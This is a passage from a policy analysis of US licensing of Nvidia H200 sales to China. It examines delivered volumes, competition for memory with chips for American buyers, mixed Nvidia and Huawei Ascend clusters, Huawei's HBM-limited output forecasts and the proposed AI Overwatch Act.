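US licensing allowed Nvidia to sell close to the cap. In March, Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that officials were considering a limit of 75,000 chips per company, or 750,000 for ten buyers. The limit reported in August was higher, at 100,000 for some companies.

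Nvidia also had enough H200s for the lower estimates. It had 700,000 in stock in late 2025 and had made about 250,000 more by early March, according to IFP. The larger estimates would have required at least another million, at a time when Nvidia was short of parts for its newer chips.

There is also little sign that Chinese companies lost interest. They had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January. While chips were held at the border, some considered buying them on the black market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. In April, The Next Web (2026) put the price of a B300 server in China at about $1 million, nearly double the US price. A crackdown on smuggling had raised the price, but companies were still willing to pay it.

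Every estimate therefore wrongly assumed that Beijing would let companies import what they wanted. The government had already given reason to doubt this by discouraging purchases of the H20 and stopping those of the RTX Pro 6000D.

The 50,000 H200s added less than 3 per cent to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Sales at the cap would have increased that total by about half. In IFP's 8-bit calculation, 50,000 H200s reduce the US advantage in new computing power from 9.8:1 to 9.5:1, assuming the same smuggling as before. If Beijing also admitted the 600,000 chips reported to be in Hong Kong, the advantage would fall to 6.6:1. The earlier estimates could therefore still prove partly right, but later than expected.

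### Whether H200s for China displace chips for Americans

The January rule requires promises about American supply. IFP argued that Nvidia could plausibly make them for chips already in stock, but not for new ones.

American customers had largely stopped buying Hoppers. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. However, cloud companies were still renting out all the Hoppers they owned, and the typical H200 rental price had risen from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour. Some American companies might therefore have bought H200s at the $27,000 offered to Chinese customers, which was below the US online price of $30,000 to $34,000. Large buyers may already have been paying less than $27,000, so only Nvidia's private sales records could settle the question.

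New H200s need advanced factory capacity, high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the process that joins the processor to its memory. Newer chips need all three as well, and in 2026 suppliers had sold nearly everything they could make. IFP calculated the cost to American customers from the memory. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200 uses eight of the same kind, so 100,000 H200s take the memory of 75,000 B200s. Using the chips' 8-bit speeds, the computing power lost for each unit China gains is:

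(75,000 × 4,500) ÷ (100,000 × 1,979) = 1.7

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers cannot produce any more and that Nvidia would otherwise have used every stack for B200s. Rubin uses a newer type of memory, so Nvidia cannot use the H200's stacks in it. Any effect on Rubin would take longer to appear, because suppliers would first have to change what they make.

Nvidia's best defence is that it could fill many Chinese orders from stock. It also stopped making H200s in early March while it waited for Beijing's approval, and used the capacity for Rubin instead. But this switch is IFP's best evidence that the chips compete for the same capacity. Later that month Jensen Huang said Nvidia would restart H200 production, although he expected the company to be "short" of Blackwells and Rubins.

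Making H200s for China can delay chips for American customers even if few of the H200s reach Chinese data centres. By IFP's ratio, the 250,000 H200s made in early 2026 could have delayed up to about 190,000 B200s, equal in computing power to roughly 425,000 H100s. That maximum is more than eight times the computing power that licensed H200s had probably added in mainland China by mid-November.

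## Using imported and Chinese chips together

Many Chinese AI companies own both Nvidia and Chinese chips. They can spread inference across both fairly easily, but combining them in a single training run is difficult and rare. Chips that only do inference can still help a company train models by freeing better chips for training.

### Why mixed chips slow a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips each handle part of the data or part of the model. They then combine their results before starting the next step, so the slowest chip sets the pace. Suppose that a developer adds 10,000 Ascend 910Cs to 10,000 H200s and that each Ascend is 60 per cent as fast, in line with DeepSeek's finding. The cluster's speed, measured in H200s, depends on how the developer divides the work:

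Equal shares: 20,000 × 0.6 = 12,000

Shares matched to speed: 10,000 + (10,000 × 0.6) = 16,000

With equal shares, doubling the number of chips makes the run only 20 per cent faster.

Matching each chip's share of the work to its speed is hard even with two versions of the same chip. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ETH*, tested methods that give faster chips more of a model's layers. They used two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B, one about 1.2 times as fast as the other but with no more memory to hold extra layers. With a model of 175 billion weights, the slowest chips took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, and up to 32 per cent of the computing power sat idle. Giving the faster chips more data instead of more layers made training up to twice as fast.

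Chips from different makers also need different software. Many developers find Huawei's CANN unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them adapt code written for Nvidia's CUDA.

Even with working software, two chips can give slightly different answers to the same multiplication, for example because they add the numbers in a different order. In *H2* (2025), Tang, Li and colleagues trained a model for 300 steps on each of four unnamed chips. Its prediction error differed from that on an Nvidia A100 by 0.4 to 1.2 per cent on average. They considered this acceptable, but *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by Ant Group's Ling Team, warned that such small differences can build up over a long training run.

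Number formats are another obstacle. Only two of the five chip types that Ant Group used supported 8-bit floating-point numbers, and their specifications match those of the H100 and H20. A developer who combines H200s with chips that lack this format must run the H200s at 16 bits, which halves their speed, or use different formats in different parts of the model. The Ascend 950 should reduce this problem because it supports 8-bit training. DeepSeek was already preparing for such chips in 2025, when it said the 8-bit format of its V3.1 model was meant for "next-gen domestic chips", according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

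The chips also have to exchange data. Nvidia's communication software works only with Nvidia's chips, and general-purpose alternatives copy the data through each server's main memory, which is slow. In *HetCCL*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) present software that sends data directly between different makers' chips, with 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of one such alternative. This shortened each training step by up to 16.9 per cent. They tested only models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and expected larger gains for bigger models, which exchange more data.

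Finally, a single failed chip can stop the whole run until the developer restarts it from a saved copy. If each chip fails once every five years, a run on 10,000 chips stops about every 4.4 hours. Adding 10,000 chips that fail three times as often would make it stop about every 66 minutes. These failure rates are illustrative, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some analysts think Ascends have stability problems as well as slower links than Nvidia's chips.

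Mixed training can still work. Tang and colleagues trained a model with 100 billion weights on 768 chips of three types and on 1,024 chips of four types. When the mixed clusters processed the same amount of data per step as each type did alone, they reached 90 per cent of the separate clusters' combined speed with three types and 77 per cent with four. With three or four times as much data per step, they reached 109 and 104 per cent, partly because chips with more memory handled the parts of the model that needed it. But developers can't keep increasing the data per step, because the model eventually learns less from each token. The largest runs also use many times more chips than these tests did, so a company with enough chips of each type would usually do better to train a separate model on each.

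A developer can also move a training run from one type of chip to another. Ant Group trained Ling-Plus, a model with 290 billion weights, on 9 trillion tokens using five hardware configurations. It estimated that cheaper hardware reduced the cost per trillion tokens from 6.35 million yuan to 5.08 million. At the usual six operations per active weight per token, the run took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ FLOP run described earlier.

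### Why inference is easier to spread

To serve users, a company runs many separate copies of a finished model. One copy can run on H200s and another on Ascends without exchanging data, and the company can send fewer requests to the slower one. If a server fails, the company loses only the requests on that server. Small rounding differences also matter less than in training, where they can build up over months.

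The company still has to adapt the model to each chip, but this has become much faster. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, could run DeepSeek-V4 on the day of its release in April 2026. TrendForce reported that chips from companies other than Nvidia had typically taken months to support a new model. LMSYS also says its software supports the model on AMD chips and neural processing units, the category that includes Ascends.

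Reinforcement learning involves both inference and training. A company could generate a model's attempts at a task on Ascends and update its weights on H200s. But rounding differences matter more here, because the updates depend on how likely the model was to produce each attempt, and the two chips may calculate slightly different probabilities.

### How inference chips free H200s for training

Suppose that a company has 100,000 H200s and uses 60 per cent of them to serve users. That leaves 40,000 for training. If the company buys 50,000 other chips for inference, it can move some of the 60,000 H200s to training. The number depends on what limits the speed of inference:

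H200s freed = chips added × (speed or memory bandwidth of the added chip ÷ that of the H200)

The table uses the memory bandwidths and 8-bit speeds given earlier.

| Chips added | H200s for training, if memory bandwidth limits inference | H200s for training, if calculating speed limits inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 50,000 H20s | 81,700 | 47,500 |
| 50,000 Ascend 910Cs | 73,300 | 77,900 |
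| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 81,700 | 65,300 |

In the best case, the 50,000 H20s more than double the company's training capacity, although they count as only 7,500 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 36 days instead of 73. A rule that allowed imports only for inference would therefore still help Chinese companies train models.

The company can free at most 60,000 H200s, which limits the gain. If memory bandwidth is the constraint, 72,000 H20s would be enough to free them all, and any more would not help training.

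The argument also assumes that the company would otherwise have used H200s for the same inference. If it uses the new chips to serve additional users, its training capacity stays at 40,000 H200s, and the new chips help training only if the company would otherwise have taken H200s away from training to serve those users. The freed H200s must also be close together and have fast enough links between servers. H200s spread over many cities to give users quick answers would be hard to combine in one training run.

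Beijing's reported guidance from July 2026, which reserved H200 imports for training, follows the same logic.

### Which chips Chinese developers have used

Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFlytek's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. The company followed it a year later with a reasoning model, Spark X1.

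According to Hugging Face, Baidu used more than 5,000 of its own Kunlun chips to continue training an existing model for Qianfan-VL. This shows that the chips can work together in large numbers, but it doesn't establish that Baidu trained the whole model on them.

DeepSeek is the best-documented case. It trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. After its R1 model succeeded in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had persistent technical problems when it tried to train R2, R1's planned successor. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* says DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek then used Nvidia's chips for training and Huawei's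 for inference, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025).

Reports conflict on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Tom's Hardware says it used Huawei's Ascends. But *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) says DeepSeek's technical report claims only that its method of dividing the model among chips worked on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) still said Ascends were mainly used to run DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek therefore probably trained V4 mostly on Nvidia chips.

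Huawei has made some progress since the R2 failure. In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train V4, adjusting all its weights, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model after its initial training and usually takes much less computation. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training despite success in inference.

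In September 2026 DeepSeek also released programming tools for Ascend chips and, with Huawei, a system that links 128 Ascend 950s. It promoted TileLang, an open-source programming language that it considers simpler than CUDA, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*.

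It is less clear when DeepSeek will train on Ascends. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on Chinese chips was a priority and that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. But in September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) said that DeepSeek would use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference and had no current plans to train on them. Two months later, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reported that the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware for V5. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or it may intend to use other Ascend 950s for V5.

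The Inner Mongolia cluster could free many Nvidia chips even if DeepSeek uses it only for inference. At 8-bit precision, 160,000 Ascend 950DTs can calculate about as fast as 81,000 H200s, more than had probably reached mainland China under licence by mid-November. But delivery could take more than a year, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). DeepSeek says a shortage of computing power limits how many V4-Pro requests it can serve, so new users may take up much of the added capacity.

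The largest technology companies divide the work similarly. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman reported that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Alibaba announced its own inference chip that August, but its later Zhenwu 810E is meant for training as well.

In practice the division is less strict, because companies also use many Nvidia chips for inference. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that Western hardware still generated most of DeepSeek's tokens after Washington agreed in 2025 to let H20 sales resume. Companies could therefore free Nvidia chips for other work by moving more inference to Ascends, if Huawei can make enough of them.

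### What a single total leaves out

Adding up a country's chips in H100-equivalents can give a misleading picture of how much training it can do. Suppose that two companies each need the memory bandwidth of 60,000 H200s to serve their users:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 100,000 H200s | 50,000 H200s and 72,000 H20s |
| Total H100-equivalents | 100,000 | about 61,000 |
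| Chips serving users | 60,000 H200s | 72,000 H20s |
| H200s left for training | 40,000 | 50,000 |

Company B has about 40 per cent less computing power in total but a quarter more for training.

A national total also doesn't show how many companies share the chips. Blablová and Rahman calculated that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough for 100 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. They still doubted that the chips could produce a leading model, because dozens of developers shared them, much of the capacity went to inference, and large Ascend clusters had run at low utilisation.

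Nick Corvino argued in his estimate for ChinaTalk that China needs its best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, for training, so it could have plenty of computing power for inference but too little for training.

Aqib Zakaria's total for chips inside China is 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which falls to about 690,000 without Chinese chips and H20s. The lower figure is a rough estimate of the foreign chips that are generally easiest for Chinese developers to train on. The H200s delivered by mid-November 2026 probably added about 7 per cent to this group, a larger share than they added to the whole stock.

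## Do Nvidia's sales slow or speed Huawei's chip production?

Nvidia's sales to China have probably had little effect on how many AI chips Huawei makes, and this will probably remain true until about 2028. Huawei can sell nearly everything it produces, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its output more than a lack of customers does. Nvidia's sales may matter more for software, because developers who can't get Nvidia's chips have to learn to use Huawei's.

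### Two claims and their predictions

Nvidia and administration officials say Nvidia's sales to China hold Huawei back. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the officials hope Nvidia will draw customers away from Chinese chipmakers, depriving them of revenue and the feedback they need to improve their products. ITIF adds that moving between Nvidia's CUDA software and Huawei's CANN causes costly delays, so developers who have switched may not want to switch back.

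One view is that a ban helps Huawei. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that cutting off American chips would push China to develop its own more effectively. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

IFP and McGuire reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, whatever Nvidia does, so imports would add to China's computing power without replacing any of Huawei's output. IFP also expects Beijing to guarantee customers for Huawei, for example by barring American AI chips from critical infrastructure, as it did with products from the American memory maker Micron in 2023.

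The "ban" columns below show the expected effects of the April 2025 ban, and the "sales resume" columns show those of the July 2025 reversal and the 2026 H200 licences.

| | Sales displace Huawei: ban | Sales displace Huawei: sales resume | Manufacturing limits Huawei: ban | Manufacturing limits Huawei: sales resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | rises | falls or grows more slowly | unchanged | unchanged |
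| Orders | grow | shrink | exceed output | still exceed output |
| Prices | rise | fall | rise | fall |
| Market share | rises | falls | rises | falls |

Both claims predict the same changes in prices and market share, so only output and orders can tell them apart.

### Output and orders since the ban

Huawei's output has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

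Huawei had obtained many of the parts for its 2025 chips before the ban, which weakens this apparent support for Nvidia's claim. TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in violation of US export controls. Chinese companies had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27 per cent more than in 2023. Nvidia was selling about a million H20s a year in China at the time, so competition from the H20 did not stop Huawei from preparing to expand.

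Huawei's orders also support the view of IFP and McGuire. In spring 2026, the company expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year from orders it already had, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China*. The newspaper's sources said the total could rise if production grew faster than planned, which implies that demand exceeded Huawei's supply.

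Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by late August, according to Liang's *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026). The first sizeable batches of H200s had just reached ByteDance and Tencent. In October, Huawei still could not fully meet demand and planned almost no exports, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026).

This evidence is limited because Nvidia sold little after the ban. Its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 equal a fifth of Huawei's expected revenue for the year. Customers also knew that Beijing might not admit the H200s they ordered, which gave them a reason to order Ascends as well. Large, unrestricted imports could have a different effect, because companies have limited budgets. A million H200s at $27,000 each would cost $27 billion, more than twice Huawei's expected revenue.

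The best guide to how larger Nvidia sales would affect Huawei is 2024, when Huawei shipped half a million Ascend chips even though Nvidia sold a million H20s. But the H200 is a much stronger competitor than the H20, so it is less certain that a million H200s would displace no Huawei chips than that the roughly 50,000 that probably reached the mainland displaced none.

### Prices and market share

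Public figures don't show whether the ban raised Huawei's prices. Dividing Huawei's revenue by the estimated number of chips gives about $9,300 per chip in 2025 and $8,000 in 2026. These are far below the $26,000 estimated earlier for a 910C, so the chip counts or the price estimate must be wrong, unless much of the output never appears in Huawei's sales.

SemiAnalysis's count of 653,000 910Cs for 2025 may be too high, and a lower count would explain the 2025 revenue. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 chips in 2025, which would have brought in about $7.8 billion at $26,000 each.

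IDC put Nvidia's market share at 34 per cent and Huawei's at 28 per cent in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments grew by at most 272,000. If Nvidia had shipped as many chips as a year earlier and nothing else had changed, Huawei's share would have been about 23 per cent with the same output.

凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included the B200 and B300. Few of the chips can have been licensed H20s or H200s, because Nvidia delivered hardly any of either in that period. Some were probably weaker chips that comply with US rules, and others may have been smuggled.

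According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, although the company acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. He may have been counting a later period, or revenue instead of chips. Market share is also a poor measure of which chips are used for the most demanding work. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models.

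### Why memory sets the limit

Huawei can get enough dies to make far more Ascend chips than it has memory for. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make more than a million Ascend dies with less than a tenth of its advanced capacity. But each Ascend 910C needs about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which US controls restrict, and CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only starting to produce it. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, whereas Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited memory.

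SemiAnalysis concluded that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Huawei has since found a partial way around the shortage. The Ascend 950PR probably uses memory similar to the kind in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities. SemiAnalysis had considered such memory but thought it too slow for leading models.

The 950PR is also the Huawei chip most exposed to competition from Nvidia. HBM does not limit its production, and the H200 has twice its 8-bit speed and three times its memory bandwidth. If Chinese companies could freely buy H200s, some would probably order fewer 950PRs, which make up about half of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

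### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column of the table below converts these chip counts using the speeds given earlier, and its total is close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
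| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 867,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s:

880,000 ÷ 23 million = 3.8%

At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's share would reach only 6 per cent. Foreign HBM accounts for about two-fifths of Huawei's total, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. Epoch AI's smuggling figure is speculative because it comes from unexplained jumps in two memory distributors' revenue.

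Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make up to 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. It assumed that CXMT would increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei would get 75 per cent of this memory in 2026 and 65 per cent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers took more. Huawei would also get all the HBM from XMC, a smaller producer.

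Huawei's output would then reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's. By memory bandwidth, its share would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of the ranges, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much computing power as Huawei.

The forecast depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI assumed that CXMT would reach each wafer figure only at the end of the year and that a wafer would take five months to become part of a finished chip. Without these assumptions, its estimate of the 950DTs Huawei would make with Chinese HBM in 2026 would rise from 240,000 to about 960,000, but Huawei's total output would still be only 5.4 per cent of Nvidia's.

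Smuggling more memory would not let Huawei catch up with Nvidia either. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied to it in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and the memory would cost over $40 billion.

### McGuire's forecast and the optimists

McGuire started from published estimates of chip production instead of memory supply. He made a median forecast and an aggressive one with twice as many chips.

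| Year | Ascends, median | Ascends, aggressive | Computing power relative to Nvidia's, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | about 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | about 2% |

In McGuire's median forecast, Huawei's share is under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. Epoch AI's count for 2025 matches his aggressive forecast, and its count for 2026 is midway between his median and aggressive forecasts. His median forecast therefore seems too low for Huawei's production, but his conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output is growing so much faster.

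Industry analysts sound much more optimistic about Chinese chipmakers. Morgan Stanley expects them to supply 86 per cent of a $67 billion Chinese market in 2030, according to the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a higher forecast.

These forecasts measure share of the Chinese market, while Epoch AI's and McGuire's measure computing power. Huawei and its Chinese rivals could supply most of that market, especially if Beijing keeps Nvidia's chips out, while producing far less computing power than Nvidia. Morgan Stanley's figures imply sales of about $58 billion for all Chinese suppliers in 2030, half of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026.

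### Huawei's roadmap

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. McGuire notes that the 960 will be Huawei's first chip to beat the H200 in both processing speed and memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first to come close to Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in 2024.

SMIC cannot help much with these gains. US controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei therefore has to use larger dies or put more of them in each chip, which increases the risk of defects.

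Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits. The company is trying it first in phone chips, which are smaller and easier to cool, and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips will probably have stacked circuits two years earlier. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

Huawei is more competitive in building large systems. It plans to link 8,192 Ascend 950 chips in one system, while Nvidia's current systems link 72. But Huawei's links slow down when many distant chips exchange data at once, and the company has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this matters.

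### Software learning

A ban is most likely to help Huawei with its software, which it can improve even while manufacturing limits its chip production. When AI developers move their work to Ascend chips, they find faults and bottlenecks that Huawei can fix in CANN and in later chips. Better software then attracts more developers. Epoch AI thinks this cycle has begun but is at an early stage, because Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

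Better software would make each Ascend chip more useful, though it would not increase the number of chips. If it raised the 910C's performance from 60 per cent of an H100's, as DeepSeek found, to the 76 per cent implied by its specifications, the same chips would do about a quarter more work. That gain would be larger than any Huawei could get from the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate.

Huang worries most about this effect. He said on a podcast that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, because models around the world might then run best on non-American hardware.

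It is uncertain how much Nvidia could limit Chinese developers' shift to Huawei by selling more chips. SemiAnalysis points out that Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on several makers' chips, so large developers can support a second platform without giving up the first. Huawei is also making it easier to switch by publishing many parts of CANN for others to modify and adapting Ascends to popular tools such as PyTorch. The Ascend 950 supports the way of organising calculations that CUDA uses. Chinese developers would probably do some of the work of supporting Huawei's chips even if they had plenty of Nvidia's, since Beijing wants them to use Chinese hardware.

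Sales could still slow the process by making it less urgent. A company that can run everything on Nvidia's chips has less reason to assign its best engineers to CANN. The Chinese commentators reviewed by Wang and Delach share this concern, which suggests the dependence argument is more than a sales pitch.

### Investment and smaller chipmakers

A ban can also raise Huawei's profits without increasing its output, because customers with fewer alternatives will pay more. Huawei could invest that money in factories and produce more later. But a 10 per cent price rise would bring in about $1.2 billion a year on its expected 2026 sales, which is small compared with China's chip subsidies of up to $70 billion.

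Much of the investment also began before the H20 ban. SemiAnalysis had described a rapid expansion of Huawei's own factories in 2024. Two more plants to make chips for Huawei were due to open in late 2026, but the supply of memory would still limit how many Ascend chips Huawei could finish.

Smaller chipmakers may have gained more from the ban than Huawei because they had fewer guaranteed customers. Fortune (2025) reported that Cambricon's revenue rose 4,300 per cent. IDC found that nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers it tracked increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. Cambricon had 5 per cent of the market, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7 per cent. Their growth could limit Huawei's, since they compete with it for Chinese HBM.

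### When sales could start to displace Huawei's chips

Nvidia's claim will become more plausible if Chinese memory makers catch up with demand. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Chinese supplies for Huawei. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at least 12 times the 2028 forecast.

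That could be enough to fill the Chinese market. Epoch AI assumed for this scenario that each Ascend would be about four times as fast as an H100, so Huawei would make 3 to 4.5 million chips. At $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumed for the 950DT, they would cost $60 billion to $90 billion, compared with Morgan Stanley's forecast of $67 billion for the whole market. Huawei would then have to compete for customers, and each Nvidia chip sold in China could replace an Ascend. The calculation is rough because prices and budgets could change a lot by 2030.

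The United States could also speed Huawei's chip production by relaxing its controls on memory or chipmaking equipment. SemiAnalysis reported that Beijing asked for looser HBM controls during the 2025 trade talks. Granting that request would probably help Huawei's output far more than any decision on the H20 or H200 has.

Until then, the best test would be for Beijing to let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If Huawei still sold every Ascend it made, IFP's claim would have passed a much harder test than the small deliveries of 2026 provided. Cancelled Ascend orders, price cuts or a sudden push to export the chips would suggest that Nvidia was right about displacement.

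## Whether the looser policy can last to 2030

BIS will probably still be considering licences for the H200 when President Trump leaves office in January 2029. After that, the policy depends mainly on the next president. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but seemed likely to leave the H200 policy in place with extra conditions.

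The looser policy, BIS's case-by-case review of the H200 and similar chips, can last even if few chips reach China. It stayed in force after Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

### Who can stop or extend the sales

Nvidia can sell an H200 to a Chinese company only if BIS licenses the export, Beijing allows the import and no law forbids the sale. Each party in the table can therefore stop the sales on its own.

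| Who | Instrument | Speed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Order to BIS, or a tariff proclamation | Days | The 25 per cent tariff took effect the day after Trump proclaimed it |
| BIS | Letter to a company, new rule, or withdrawal of a licence | Same day for a letter, days for a rule | The H20 letter of April 2025 |
| Congress | Law | Months or years | The GAIN AI Act, which failed in 2025 |
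| Beijing | Import permission, or private guidance to companies | Days | The guidance against the H20 in August 2025 |
| Nvidia | Decision to ship or not | Immediate | The halt of November 2026 |

BIS normally issues export licences for four years, so one issued in May 2026 could remain valid until May 2030. But the agency can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and it could return the H200 to a presumption of denial by issuing another rule. BIS answers to the president, so a new president could end the policy within days of taking office. Congress would have to pass a law to bind both Trump and his successor.

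Trump's officials have disagreed about the policy. In February 2026 the State Department pushed for tighter licence terms, while BIS head Jeffrey Kessler reportedly pressed his staff to approve licences faster. Trump has made the main decisions himself, so the policy depends more on his judgement than on an agreed strategy. According to Lawfare, the administration used chip restrictions as a flexible tool of trade policy in its 2025 reversals, whereas earlier administrations had refused to negotiate over security controls.

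### The AI Overwatch Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first version of this bill on 21 January 2026, eight days after BIS issued the H200 rule. That version banned Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). For weaker chips, it gave Congress 30 days to review each licence. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, traced this procedure to the oversight of arms sales since 1976.

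Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with two other Republicans and three Democrats. In June, Representative Brian Mast offered a nearly identical text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

Both texts require BIS to refuse every licence for a data centre chip that meets any of these tests:

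- a TPP of 21,000 or more
- a performance density of 21 or more, with a TPP of at least 1,600
- a first sale after 1 January 2026 and performance above roughly the 2023 thresholds

The H200 narrowly passes, with a TPP of 15,824 and a performance density of 19.4, calculated using the H100's circuit area of 814 square millimetres. The B30A would fail the first test. The third test would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China as fast as the H200.

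BIS could still license the H200, but only after an interruption:

1. All existing licences for China end on the day the bill becomes law.
2. BIS refuses every new application within one business day, until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress a national AI strategy.
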